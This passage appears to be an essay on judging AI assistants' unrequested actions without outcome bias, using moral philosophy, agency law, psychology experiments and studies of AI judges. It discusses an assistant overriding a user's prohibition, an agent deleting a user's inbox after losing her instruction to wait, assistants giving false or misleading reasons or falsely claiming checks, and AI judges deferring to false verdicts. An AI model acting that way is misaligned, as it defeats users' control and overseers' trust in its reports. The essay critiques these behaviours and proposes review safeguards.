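Nagel extends the point to decisions made under uncertainty. He argues that if the American Revolution had ended in a bloody failure and worse repression, its leaders would still have made a noble attempt, but they would have had to blame themselves for what they helped bring on their compatriots. In his view, no one making such a choice can guarantee beforehand that they will not deserve blame, because the outcome determines what they have done.

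The objection is that luck cannot change how much blame a person deserves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) bases this on the Control Principle, which says that a moral judgment of a person may rest only on what that person could control. Two drivers who both neglected their brakes therefore deserve the same judgment, whether or not a child was in the road. Nagel takes this objection seriously. He compares holding people accountable for chance to strict liability, or legal liability without fault, which "may have its legal uses but seems irrational as a moral position".

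He does not think the conflict has a solution. Adam Smith held that praise and blame belong to the intention, but admitted that consequences strongly affect how people feel in particular cases. Criminal law is also divided. In the United States, attempted murder generally carries a lighter penalty than murder, but the Model Penal Code, a proposed model for American criminal law, prescribes the same punishment for some attempts as for the completed crimes.

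Michael Zimmerman keeps part of both views. Someone who commits murder is responsible for a death and someone who tries and fails is not, but the two may be equally blameworthy. The murderer is responsible for more things, but not to a greater degree. In Case A, this would mean that if the rebooking fails, there is more to put right, such as a missed meeting and a night in an airport hotel, but the decision to rebook is no worse.

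A reviewer can adopt that conclusion without settling the philosophical dispute. Nagel agrees that one can assess a decision by what could be known at the time, and denies only that this assessment is complete. The rest of his account concerns blame, which he says fits only certain kinds of object. To blame a man is to judge him bad, which differs from judging that his act or his existence is bad. It is unclear whether an AI assistant can deserve blame in this sense, but the people who built it and gave it access certainly can.

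Nagel's account also limits how much luck can affect blame. In cases of negligence, he suggests, overall culpability is roughly the fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. Zero fault then means zero blame, however bad the outcome, so the assistant in Case A is not to blame when its action fails. Taken literally, though, the formula would also mean zero blame in Case B whenever the deletion did no harm, yet Nagel's driver who didn't check his brakes still deserves some blame when he hits nobody. Nagel adds that some things are so bad in themselves, or so risky, "that no results can make them all right".

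He also insists that people can make genuine judgments of this kind before they know the result. A parent who has negligently left a baby in a bath with the tap on knows, while rushing upstairs, that this was awful if the baby has drowned and merely careless if not. Someone who thinks results should count ought to be able to say in advance what difference each result would make. Many of Baron and Hershey's participants could not have done so, because they said the result should make no difference and then let it change their ratings.

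Baron and Hershey give two practical reasons for punishing people more when the harm is worse. First, we usually don't know exactly what the person knew, and serious harm is a clue to serious negligence. Second, a simple rule may set a clearer example for others, even when the facts are known. The first reason weakens as logs record more of what an assistant knew, and both concern punishment, not the quality of a decision.

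### What the law expects of an uninvited helper

Roman lawyers faced a similar problem when someone looked after another person's affairs without being asked. Suppose a man goes abroad, his roof starts to fall in, and a neighbour pays for the repair. If the house then burns down, does the owner owe the neighbour the cost of the repair?

The jurist Ulpian held that a neighbour who makes a repair for an owner without being asked can recover his costs if the repair was useful when he began it, even if it did the owner no good in the end. The same applies to someone who pays to treat a sick slave who later dies. Ulpian's opinion is in book 3, title 5 of the Digest, the emperor Justinian's collection of legal writings. Lawyers call this body of rules *negotiorum gestio*, the management of another's affairs without a mandate.

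Good intentions were not enough, however. Another jurist, Proculus, raised the case of someone repairing a house that its owner had abandoned as not worth the repair. Ulpian sided with Celsus, who held that a helper who does something unnecessary or burdens the owner has not managed the affair properly. A helper could recover his costs despite bad luck after he began, but not if he had wrongly thought the repair was useful to the owner.

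Jansen (2012), in *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)*, confirms that lawyers have traditionally applied an objective test. Some modern writers would reimburse any helper whose mistake was not negligent, but Jansen says the law has never accepted this and that it leads to highly implausible results. Like an assessment of decision quality, the legal test ignores the result, but it is stricter towards honest mistakes. An assistant that reasonably but wrongly believed its user wanted an early flight might have made a good decision and still fail the legal test.

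The Roman lawyer Proculus thought that a helper who started a kind of business the absent owner did not usually engage in, such as buying new slaves, should sometimes be liable even for accidental losses, while any profit went to the owner. By analogy, an assistant that starts buying shares for a user who has never invested would deserve less protection from bad luck than one that pays the usual electricity bill.

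### Presumed will, prohibition and emergency

Sections 677 to 687 of the German Civil Code cover the same situation. The English translation provided by the Federal Ministry of Justice uses "voluntary agent" (helper) for someone who handles another person's affairs without instructions or any other entitlement, and "principal" (owner) for the other person.

Under section 677, the helper must act as the owner's interests require, taking account of the owner's real or presumed will. If the intervention matches both the owner's interests and will, the helper can claim expenses under section 683. If it does not, the owner only has to hand over whatever he gained from it, under section 684. But if the owner approves the intervention afterwards, the helper can claim expenses.

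Under section 678, a helper who should have realised that the owner did not want the help owes compensation for any resulting damage, even if the helper was not otherwise at fault. The Swiss rule is more explicit about luck. Under article 420 of the Swiss Code of Obligations, in droit-bilingue.ch's *Federal Act of 30 March 1911* (1911), someone who acts against the owner's known will is liable even for chance events, unless those would have happened anyway or the owner's prohibition was itself immoral or illegal.

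Suppose a traveller tells a friend not to touch her bookings, but he moves her to another flight and a storm strands her. Under the Swiss rule, he would be liable for the storm's effects unless he could prove that it would have stranded her on the old flight too. If he had acted usefully and in keeping with her wishes, she would ordinarily have borne the loss herself. So luck does count under the law, but who bears it depends largely on permission.

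The law holds helpers to a lower standard in emergencies. Under Section 680, a helper who tries to avert imminent danger to the owner is responsible only for intent and gross negligence, and the Swiss article is also more lenient toward such helpers. Both rules protect a helper who makes an ordinary mistake in a hurry.

Section 681 also requires the helper to tell the owner as soon as appropriate and, if waiting would not be dangerous, to await the owner's decision. In Case B the assistant could safely have left the folders until morning. In Case A the last seat might sell overnight, but that is more a loss than a danger, and an assistant that could hold a seat and wake the user would have little excuse for not doing so.

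These rules differ from country to country. Jansen describes the German version as extremely wide, while Austrian law starts from the principle that intervening in another person's affairs is normally unlawful. He writes that the modern common law has no general institution of this kind and grants similar remedies only in highly specific circumstances. Sheehan (2008), in *Negotiorum Gestio*, disagrees about England, arguing that English law does recognise the concept and lets people who intervene recover their expenses and any loss they suffer in doing so.

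### What carries over to an assistant

An assistant has no legal standing, so it cannot claim expenses or owe damages. The German rules refer to "a person" who helps. Section 682 limits the liability of helpers who lack the legal capacity to make contracts, but that does not make a program a helper. If an assistant causes harm, any claim has to be against a person or a company, and these provisions do not determine which.

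The rules would also not cover every unrequested action by a human helper. They apply when the helper has neither instructions nor another entitlement to act, and a user who has given standing permission for rebookings has arguably granted such an entitlement. The terms of that permission would then matter more. The rules are a closer analogy for an assistant that goes beyond its permissions, or one whose settings don't address the situation.

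The reasoning is still useful. Under Ulpian's rule, help is judged by how useful it was at the start, which is how a reviewer should judge an action with an uncertain result. Under the German rule about presumed will, a reviewer would ask what this user would have wanted, not what most users or the assistant's developers think is good for people. The duty to notify and wait also suits assistants well, since they can send a message with almost no effort.

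The ease of asking weakens one defence of uninvited help. Jansen reports that economists have interpreted the doctrine as a hypothetical contract that the two people would have made if reaching an agreement had not been too costly. A neighbour in ancient Rome had no quick way to reach the absent owner of a burning house, but an assistant can usually message its user within seconds. The defence then holds only when the user can't be reached, when a reply would come too late, or when replying would be more trouble for the user than it is worth.

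Leniency in an emergency makes sense for a frightened neighbour who has no time to think. Time pressure is a weaker excuse for an assistant that can compare fifty flights in a second, though the assistant may still deserve some leniency because information is missing.

Finally, the law treats compensating someone for a loss as separate from criticising the conduct that led to it. A company could likewise refund the traveller whose sound rebooking failed, as a matter of policy or fairness, without accepting that the assistant chose badly. The refund would not justify retraining the assistant to avoid such rebookings.

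### Permission and odds as separate questions

To judge an unrequested action, a reviewer therefore has to ask whether, when the assistant acted, the action was permitted and was a good bet. It was sound only if both were true.

If the user in Case A has forbidden the rebooking, they may have reasons the assistant doesn't know about, such as a plan to stay another day, and the prohibition is evidence of such reasons. If the assistant rebooks anyway, someone who counts only hours may therefore be wrong to conclude that the prohibition was a mistake and the assistant did well to ignore it.

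Even if the calculation is right, the user is entitled to decide. Jansen writes that nobody has to tolerate interventions in their affairs that are useful but not strictly necessary. Also, if users cannot rely on an assistant to respect its limits, their safest choice is to give it no access, and then they also lose the benefit of its good decisions. An assistant that thinks a rule is slowing its user down can say so and leave the rule in place until the user changes it.

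The hardest cases arise when following the rule would do serious harm. German law disregards the owner's wishes in a few situations, such as when a legal duty that the public interest requires can't be fulfilled in time without someone else's help. Legislators defined those exceptions in advance. A helper who creates a new one on the spot is relying on his own judgment about the very matter on which the owner overruled him.

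Permission also does not make a bad decision good. A user who lets an assistant "tidy up the disk" has arguably permitted the deletion in Case B, but the deletion would still lose 5.3 hours on average. The user may share responsibility for giving such broad permission, which is a reason to narrow it, but the assistant still chose badly if it could have estimated the odds.

Reviewers may be most tempted to judge by the result when the user's rules don't cover the case and they have to guess what the user would have wanted. After a pleasant surprise, a reviewer can easily assume that the user would have agreed. The fair test is whether the user would have agreed beforehand, knowing the odds but not the result.

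Approval after the event has the same weakness. If a user thanks the assistant for a forbidden rebooking that got her home early, she has accepted the ticket, and that may settle who pays for it. But the assistant still had no permission when it made the booking.

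## Whether explaining the reasoning reduces the effect

An assistant that acts unasked can explain its reasoning to the user. If the rebooking in Case A fails, the stranded traveller might judge the assistant more fairly after reading that the airline had cancelled her flight, that the new connection had a 5% chance of failing, that the assistant was trying to get her to a morning meeting, and that it had considered waiting until she woke. Psychologists and economists have tested versions of each kind of information here (the known facts, the odds, the intention and the alternatives) on people judging other people. Giving the odds, or a different ending to compare with the real one, seems to help more than giving the facts.

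### Knowing all the facts

Baron and Hershey's participants understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, but the outcome still shifted their ratings. Brownback and Kuhn tested this again in *Understanding Outcome Bias* (2019), using real money and a game too simple for anyone to reasonably suspect a missing fact.

One student, the principal, started each round with $7 and won another $6 if a die landed on a winning number. She began with one winning number out of six. Another student, the agent, had $13 and could buy her up to four more winning numbers at 50 cents each. The principal saw how many he had bought and whether she had won. She could then cut his pay by up to $4, paying 25 cents for each dollar she cut.

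Principals punished agents less when the agents had bought more winning numbers, which makes sense as a way to encourage generosity. But principals also took away 67 cents less after a win than after a loss, although the agent had no influence over the roll. Each extra number reduced the punishment by 36 cents, so a lucky roll helped the agent almost as much as buying two more numbers.

To rule out generosity after a win as the explanation, Brownback and Kuhn had 99 people recruited online, who had no stake in the roll, decide the punishments instead. Relative to the weight they gave the agent's purchases, luck affected their decisions as much as it affected the principals'. A neutral reviewer with a complete log may therefore be no fairer than the user who missed the flight.

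Another 100 people saw one round of an agent's play and guessed how many numbers he had bought on average over all 13 rounds, earning a dollar if they were close. Seeing him buy one more number raised their guesses by 0.46, and seeing a lucky roll raised them by 0.16. Luck affected their view of his character even though they had the facts about this choice. A user could make the same mistake when deciding what else to let an assistant do.

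In one version of the game, principals learned the roll only after deciding on the punishment. Each extra number then reduced the agent's punishment by 57 cents instead of 36, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). But when principals could choose for free whether to see the roll before deciding, about 90% looked, and 30% looked even when it cost them 25 cents.

Agents seemed to expect this. When they could decide whether the principal saw the roll before punishing them, they revealed 85% of wins and 46% of losses. A company could similarly announce mostly its assistant's good results, even if it fully explained every action it announced.

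### Stating the odds

People who don't know the odds tend to infer them from the result. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, gave 566 people a story much like Nagel's, in which a mother leaves her two-year-old beside a bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one version she returns to find him drowned, and in the other he is still standing there. People who read the drowning version put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, and the others put it at 47%.

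They also agreed more strongly that the mother should have expected an accident, but not that she had known or believed one was likely. In Kneer and Machery's analysis, the higher probability estimates fully accounted for the difference in perceived negligence, and negligence partly accounted for the harsher ratings of wrongness and punishment. But participants gave their verdicts before estimating the probability, so some may have chosen an estimate to fit their verdict.

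In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń asked participants to estimate the odds of harm before giving a verdict, and then tried to correct those estimates. In their story, a strawberry farmer houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years ago. This year she spends the money meant for flood barriers on refurbishing the workers' kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other an unforeseen downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

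Among 169 people who each read one version, reading that the flood had happened raised estimates of how likely it had been, as well as ratings of negligence, blame and deserved punishment. The effect was d = 0.70 for blame and d = 1.18 for punishment. Another 169 people also read that the case had gone to court, where an expert witness put the chance of a flood that year at 5%. For them, reading about the flood made no significant difference to estimates of its likelihood or ratings of negligence. It still raised blame (d = 0.38) and punishment (d = 0.63), but by about half as much.

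Stating the odds therefore corrected hindsight bias much better than outcome bias.

The expert's 5% figure did not fully correct even the participants' estimates of the odds, since more than half still put the chance of a flood higher. Mentioning a court may also have narrowed the gap by making the lucky farmer look guiltier. In a second story, about a man who speeds through an intersection to test his car, the expert's figure reduced the effects less, from 0.52 to 0.40 for blame and from 1.45 to 1.12 for punishment.

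Asking people for their own estimate before they learned the result was less effective. In the flood story it lowered the outcome's effect on blame from 0.70 to 0.56, a drop that could easily be chance. Across both stories it reduced the effect on punishment, but not significantly on blame or negligence. Kneer and Skoczeń cite a 1996 study by Pohl and Hell in which explaining hindsight bias to participants did not reduce it, so a warning at the top of an incident form may achieve little.

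### The intention behind the choice

In *Overcoming the outcome bias* (Sezer, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), participants judged someone whose fair intentions led to a bad result, someone whose selfish intentions led to a good one, or both. Those who judged both gave more weight to results than those who judged only one, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

People who judged only one of the two people paid more attention to intentions when rewarding or punishing that person and when considering whether to deal with them again. Third parties who recommended how to divide funds between investment managers were also less biased when they judged each manager separately. In the final experiment, drawing attention to intentions before participants learned the results helped those who judged both people overcome the bias.

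Francesca Gino was one of the four researchers, and journals have retracted other papers she co-wrote over concerns about data integrity. Her three co-authors state that she was not involved in collecting data for any of the five experiments (1, 2a, 2b, 3 and 4). They did so on Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators report how they collected the data for joint papers. According to a statement from August 2023, Sezer and Zhang collected and analysed all the data, and only they had access to the surveys and data files.

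The page marks two further questions as not applicable for every experiment, namely whether the co-authors have had the raw data and whether they have what they need to reproduce the results. The statements remove the most obvious reason for doubt, but they come from the researchers themselves and are not a replication.

A reviewer may also learn less from an assistant's intentions than from a person's. The assistant in Case A and the one in Case B that deleted the folders both meant to save their users time. A truthful statement of purpose would sound equally reassuring in both cases, although only one of the actions was worth the risk.

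An explanation can also suggest how much of the result was due to the decision maker. Savani and King (2015), in *Perceiving outcomes as determined by external forces*, argue that outcome bias arises partly because people underestimate how much outside forces determine outcomes. In their first experiment, people who viewed someone's interactions with the world as events, instead of actions or choices, were less susceptible to the bias. They also report an ethical judgment task and conclude that thinking in terms of events helps people recognise outside causes.

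An event-based account of Case A would be that the inbound plane landed late. This is fair, because the assistant chose well and the delay was bad luck. But an event-based account of Case B, such as "the folders were removed during a cleanup", leaves out the choice that a reviewer needs to examine. Any wording that makes people overlook a bad result could also make them overlook a bad decision.

### Picturing the other result

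Kneer and Skoczeń gave another group the flood story with both endings and told them which one had happened. For this group, the outcome no longer had a significant effect on the perceived odds or on judgments of the farmer's negligence. Its effect fell from 1.22 to 0.44 on punishment and from 0.94 to 0.48 on blame. In the intersection story, the effect on blame disappeared.

Showing people two decision makers who differ only in their luck has a similar effect. Kneer and Machery described the two mothers side by side to 95 people and asked them to rate both. Between 87% and 96% gave the two mothers the same rating for wrongness, blame and permissibility, but only 64% did so for punishment.

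When Kneer and Machery asked 89 other people directly whether the mothers should be judged alike, at least 82% agreed on each of the first three questions, but only 52% agreed that they deserved equal punishment. Seeing the stories together makes the purpose of the question fairly obvious, so some people may have matched their answers to seem consistent. Still, the outcome shifted the ratings of Baron and Hershey's students, who also saw both versions of each case but not side by side.

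These results seem to contradict Sezer and colleagues, who found that judging two people together made the bias worse. The discrepancy probably comes from the pairs being compared. The two mothers made the same choice, so comparing them shows that only luck made their results different. Sezer and colleagues' pairs differed in both intention and result, and the results may have been easier to compare. If so, a reviewer of the failed rebooking should compare it with the same rebooking on a night when the connection held. Comparing it with a deletion that happened to do no harm could make the reckless assistant look better.

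The table gives the effect size (d) of the flood on blame and punishment in each version of the farmer story. Each version had different participants, and the d for the side-by-side version is not strictly comparable with the others.

| What people had besides the story and its ending | Did the flood change the perceived odds? | Effect on blame | Effect on punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | 0.70 | 1.18 |
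| Their own estimate of the odds, made before the ending | Yes | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| The ending that did not happen | Not significantly | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| An expert's figure of 5% | Not significantly | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| The lucky and unlucky farmers side by side | Barely | 0.49 | 0.63 |

Punishment depends on the result in every row, and about half of those who compared the two farmers thought they deserved different punishments. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that the result is part of most people's idea of deserved punishment but mostly not part of their idea of blame. So a reviewer who reads a good explanation and is then asked "What should happen to this assistant?" may still be swayed by luck. Asking how good the decision was is more likely to get a judgment of the decision itself.

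None of these experiments tested an explanation of the options that the decision maker rejected. From such an explanation, the user can see that the choice had reasons, but also learns which option to look up afterwards. If the assistant mentions a later flight that it turned down and that flight lands on time, the user could judge the assistant more harshly for having mentioned it, just as participants in Baron and Hershey's experiment judged the man who took the certain $200 more harshly when he had missed a win.

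### Robots that gave their reasons

Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024), in *REX*, tested explanations from household robots that could not do exactly what their users had asked. In one of the six stories, the user asks the robot to put groceries on the kitchen counter, but someone else in the household has told it to keep the counter clear, so it puts the groceries on the kitchen table. Each of 162 people read one story in four versions and explained whether the robot's behaviour was appropriate and the explanation helpful. The table gives the shares of these written answers.

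| What the robot did | Behaviour appropriate | Explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, without explanation | 24.6% | 13.5% |
| Acted, and named the type of conflict | 47.5% | 58% |
| Acted, and described the conflict in detail | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| Acted, described the conflict and gave its reason for the substitute | 76.5% | 93.2% |

Trust and satisfaction also rose when the explanation included the reasoning. The robot made a substitution in each of the last three versions, so the rise from 47.5% to 76.5% appears to come from the explanation. One participant concluded that "the fault was not on the robot".

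The stories did not vary how the substitution turned out, so they can't show whether an explanation narrows the gap in ratings between actions that worked and actions that failed. If an explanation raised ratings of both equally, the gap would not change. Fewer sound actions would get a thumbs down, but some reckless ones would also win approval.

A good explanation did not make people accept every action. In another story, the user asks the robot to walk the dogs, which it can't do, so it opens the back door to let them out. Across the three versions in which the robot acted, 65% of participants called this inappropriate, mostly because the dogs might escape or the house was no longer secure. The comments Lee and colleagues quote are about what could have happened, so these participants were judging the risk.

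Bad odds are much easier to see with an open door than with a list of old folders. Lee and colleagues also had 24 people interact with a physical robot in scenarios about safety, privacy or extra work. Of the eight who got the safety scenarios, seven considered the risks severe and five said the robot should not make substitutions on its own.

Honest explanations can also lower acceptance. In a third story, the robot cleans the counter because it knows the user's routine, and participants found it unsettling that it had learned this without their knowledge. A developer who tunes explanations for approval would have a reason to omit such details.

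Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, studied explanations after failures. Participants chose 60 times whether to let a simulated robot deliver medicine in a hospital or steer it themselves. The robot succeeded 75% of the time. After a failure, it sent a short explanation, a longer one with a remedy, an apology with a promise, or a denial of fault.

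Mangalindan and colleagues used the choices of 16 people to fit a model in which trust is either high or low and can change after each delivery. The first column below gives the estimated chance that high trust stayed high after the event, and the second gives the estimated chance that low trust became high.

| What happened | High trust stayed high | Low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 21% |
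| Failure, short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Failure, denial | 88% | 0% |

The long explanation regained the most trust after a failure, but only about half as much as a single success did. Denial was the best way to keep trust. With 16 participants, small differences between the messages are unreliable.

Mangalindan and colleagues compared messages only after the robot failed, so their study doesn't measure whether a message reduces the influence of the result. They also count more trust as an improvement, which is doubtful under their own scoring. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points and a failed one lost 100, so sending the robot earned 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points on average. Steering it by hand always earned 30, though it took more effort, which the points ignore. According to the study's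 model, people with high trust always sent the robot on simple deliveries, so a message that restored their trust would lead them to choose the option with the lower average score.

### Before the result or after it

Most explanations of an unrequested action come after the result, usually because something went wrong and someone asked for one. Explanations may then lead people to judge failures less harshly, but nobody asks the assistant that deleted harmless folders to explain itself, so it still gets full credit for a lucky success. To correct both errors, an assistant would have to record its reasons for every action of a given type, including those that work.

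The experiments only modestly support the idea that judges are fairer when they hear the reasons first. In Sezer and colleagues' last experiment, hearing about intentions before the result helped, but the abstract reports this only for people who judged two individuals together. In the flood story, judges who estimated the odds before learning the result were not much fairer, while the expert's figure worked well even though it came after the flood. Accurate odds seem to help whether judges get them before or after the result.

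The case for an early explanation depends more on the person or system that writes it. An explanation written before the rebooking can't be adjusted to fit a missed connection. The writer has to state a risk, such as 5%, before anyone knows the outcome, and reviewers can later compare many such figures with what happened. An explanation written after a failure can include whatever makes the choice look reasonable, even facts the assistant found only later, and a reader would need the log to tell which facts it had when it acted.

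Before booking in Case A, the assistant would therefore briefly record the cancellation, the length of the connection, its estimate of the risk, and its reason for not waiting until morning. Even if the user read these notes only after missing the flight, hindsight would not have shaped them. The notes could still be wrong, since an assistant can misjudge a risk or give a misleading reason as easily before it acts as afterwards.

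### A persuasive reason and the real one

Kneer and Skoczeń warn that courts should choose experts carefully because an expert's risk estimate strongly influences judgments of guilt. An assistant that states its own odds acts as the expert in a judgment of its own conduct. If the assistant in Case B told its user that there was only a 1% chance that anyone needed the folders, the deletion would appear to have an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = +0.79 hours, and a careful reviewer would approve it. But the true risk was 30%, so reviewers who accepted the 1% figure would reach the wrong verdict even though they were free of hindsight bias.

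In the delivery experiment, a robot's explanations and denials seemed to affect whether people trusted it enough to rely on it, even though the reasons it gave had little to do with the real cause of its failures. The researchers had set the robot's success rate in advance and written its messages, so when a robot blamed a smudge on its camera, there was no smudge. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot was at fault, but the participants had no way to tell whether it was.

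A language model may also give a false reason without anyone having scripted it. It generates explanations much as it generates any other text, and a plausible explanation of a choice doesn't necessarily describe what led to it. In Huang's example of the Meta researcher's inbox, the agent had lost her instruction to wait. If she had asked why it was deleting her messages, it might have described a sensible tidying plan, but it could hardly have named the lost instruction as the cause.

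The example of careful and careless assistants also shows how much weight an unreliable explanation deserves. Their rebookings fail 5% of the time when they check the connection first and 55% of the time when they don't. Suppose a rebooking has failed, there is no log, and the assistant says it checked. If assistants that checked always say so, the value of that statement as evidence depends on how often an assistant that didn't check would claim it had.

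| How often assistants that skipped the check claim to have made it | Chance that this one skipped it | Expected value of the rebooking |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | +2.35 hours |
| 1 time in 10 | 27% | +0.61 hours |
| Half the time | 65% | −1.86 hours |
| Always | 79% | −2.76 hours |

If assistants that skip the check always claim to have made it, the claim gives the user no information, and the estimate stays at the 79% that the failure alone implies. The rebooking looks like a good decision only if assistants that skip the check falsely claim to have made it less than about 15% of the time. How well the assistant writes its explanation doesn't change the calculation, although it may well affect the user.

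Users can't estimate the rate of false claims from the explanations alone, but a developer can estimate it by comparing what assistants say they checked with records of the pages they opened and the commands they ran. The assistant must not be able to edit these records. This method works less well for a claim such as "I judged the risk to be small", which leaves no record unless the assistant wrote the estimate down before acting.

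## Reviewing an unrequested action step by step

A reviewer can keep most luck out of a verdict by doing most of the judging before learning the result, so the steps below follow that order. They suit a team of at least two people with access to a log, but a user working alone can follow most of them.

1. Fix the record. Someone who will not grade the decision gathers what the assistant had read, the user's rules and settings at that moment, and what else the assistant could have done, including asking. The record stops when the assistant acted, because later entries may give away the result or contain facts that nobody could have known.
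2. Decide whether the action was permitted. This comes before the odds because a reviewer who already thinks the action was a good bet may read the user's rules generously.
3. Estimate the odds and stakes before learning the result. The reviewer lists what could have happened, then puts a probability and a cost on each possibility. A reviewer who already knows the result should hand this step to someone who doesn't.
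4. Grade the decision in writing, comparing the action with the best alternative on the record. Once the result is out, it is harder to adjust a written grade without anyone noticing.
5. Open the result and use it to revise the odds for similar actions. The grade changes only if the result exposes something that the assistant knew or could easily have checked and that the record left out.
6. Write one verdict on the decision and another on repair, meaning what to restore, whom to compensate and what to change. Many people think a bad result deserves a response, and a separate verdict lets them say so without lowering the grade.

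### Cases A and B

Suppose the user in Case A misses her connection, while nobody turns out to need the folders in Case B. The completed reviews might look like this.

| | Case A, rebooking | Case B, deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted? | Yes, standing permission to rebook | Yes, standing permission to tidy the disk |
| Odds, estimated blind | 5% chance of losing 10 hours | 30% chance of losing 20 hours |
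| Expected value compared with waiting | +2.35 hours | −5.3 hours |
| Verdict on the decision | Good | Bad |
| Result | Lost 10 hours | Saved 1 hour |
| Revised risk for the next one | About 7% | About 27% |
| Verdict on repair | Find her a seat, consider paying for the hotel, leave the permission alone | Recover the folders while that is still possible, require approval for deletions |

The expected value of +2.35 hours compares booking with waiting until morning, but the assistant could also have woken the user to ask. Suppose she would count the broken sleep as half an hour lost. Suppose also that she might have had a reason to refuse that the assistant could not see, such as a plan to stay another day, and that booking the new flight would then lose her 8 hours. Asking is better if the chance of such a reason is above 0.5 / 8, or about 6%. Her standing permission to rebook makes such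 a reason less likely, so a reviewer could reasonably call the decision to book without asking good. Asking was plainly better in Case B, because the folders could wait until morning.

To revise the odds, the reviewer needs to know how much evidence the first estimate was based on. Suppose the 5% came from 40 similar connections, 2 of them missed. The new failure makes that 3 in 41, or about 7%, and the next rebooking still gains about 2.0 hours on average. Rebooking would lose time on average only after ten missed connections in a row, or five if the 5% had come from only 20 connections. In Case B, suppose the 30% came from 3 harmful deletions in 10. One more deletion that happens to do no harm makes it 3 in 11, and the next deletion still loses about 4.7 hours on average.

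### Lessons that overreact

A review usually ends with a lesson for next time, and that lesson can reintroduce the influence of luck. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested this on AI agents that write notes about their own runs and read them before later ones. In each of 256 invented tasks, such as sending invoices, an agent could use either of two tools. According to the log, one had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its past runs and the other in 50% to 70%. A scripted earlier run had used one of the tools and either succeeded or hit a temporary error. A language model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then saw the log, the previous result and the lesson, and named the tool it would use next.

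When the better tool failed by chance, the models named the worse one 11.6% of the time if they had read the lesson from that failure, and 0.4% of the time if they had read an irrelevant note instead. The lesson contained no evidence that wasn't already in the log. When the worse tool succeeded by luck, the lesson made almost no difference (0.4% against 0.3%).

Part of this may be reasonable caution, since a recent failure can be a sign that a tool is currently broken. In half the tasks, the log included a note that failures were independent one-off events. The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points in those tasks, compared with about 18 in the tasks without that note. The models also differed. Qwen 3.8 Max named the worse tool 39.1% of the time after reading the lesson from a failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

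Nakayashiki tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. Telling the model to judge the decision only on what was known before the outcome lowered the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after successes and failures, and inviting the model to say if nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. The second change had two parts, so we can't tell which of them helped, and neither change worked for every model. But both are easy to copy. A review form can include "no change needed" as a possible lesson, and the reviewer of Case A should tick it.

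### Hiding the result

Caplan and colleagues found that anaesthesiologists' judgments shifted by around 30 percentage points depending on the result, which is a strong reason to hide results from expert reviewers. But every reviewer in that study knew how the case had ended, so it does not measure how well they would have judged without knowing the result.

Some forensic laboratories use a similar safeguard, often called sequential unmasking. An examiner records the features of a fingerprint from a crime scene before seeing the suspect's print, and documents any later change to those notes. The aim is to avoid bias from knowing about the suspect rather than from knowing a result, but the order of work is the same as in steps 3 to 5.

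Someone other than the reviewer has to withhold the result. Asking reviewers to ignore a result they can see is a weak substitute. Most of Baron and Hershey's participants thought the result should not count, but it still affected their ratings. Letting reviewers choose whether to see it is no better, since about 90% of Brownback and Kuhn's principals looked at the die roll when looking was free.

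Blind review needs a second person, and it discards evidence when the record is incomplete, so step 5 allows the grade to be reopened in light of the result. It also doesn't prevent errors unrelated to the result, such as the students' misjudgement of the useless X-ray.

A traveller who has just spent the night in an airport hotel can't review her own case without knowing how it turned out. She can get the odds from a source unaffected by her experience, such as the share of travellers who usually make that connection. She can also describe the same booking as if she had caught the connection, and compare the two cases. In experiments, accurate odds and side-by-side comparison both reduced the effect of the result on people's judgments.

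### How the procedure goes wrong

The title of an incident report often reveals the outcome. A reviewer who opens a file called "User stranded after unapproved rebooking" already knows how the action turned out and that someone judged it unapproved. The same goes for a severity label, an earlier reader's comment or the user's thumbs down.

The best available measurement of the effect of such a label comes from language models acting as judges. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four models the complete record of an agent's work, along with tools to check it, such as access to the database the agent had changed. They then added one false sentence saying that an expert had reviewed the run and found either that the agent had failed or that it had succeeded. The sentence reversed up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had otherwise got right. Even a hedged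 remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run reversed about 10%.

In most of the wrong reversals by the two Claude models, the judge checked the work and stated the right conclusion, then deferred to the expert. False claims of failure did more damage than false claims of success on four of the five sets of tasks. When Brown and colleagues warned one judge not to rely on earlier verdicts, wrong reversals fell from 18% to 5%, but the share of its mistakes that a correct note fixed also fell, from 30% to 12%. The models were judging whether a task had been completed, not whether a decision was wise, and people may react differently. Still, it is easier to remove the label than to train reviewers to resist it. A title such as "Flight rebooking, 14 March, 02:10" doesn't reveal the outcome.

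A neutral title does little to hide the outcome if only failures get reviewed, because the reviewer can infer the result from the file's existence. Reviewing only failures also misses the reckless actions that worked. Adding a random sample of successes, drawn from the log rather than from complaints or praise, fixes both problems.

In a hypothetical month, an assistant takes 10,000 unrequested actions, and 400 of them fail. The team reviews all 400 failures and a random 400 of the 9,600 successes, so each reviewed success represents 24. If the reviewers find 120 reckless actions among the failures and 20 among the sampled successes, the full set of successes probably includes about 480 reckless actions. A team that reviewed only the failures would have missed about four fifths of the reckless actions.

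A small team can start by reviewing fewer actions. If 5% of successful actions are reckless, a random sample of 59 successful actions has a 95% chance of containing at least one reckless one. It makes sense to sample deletions and payments more heavily than file names, and to report each type separately.

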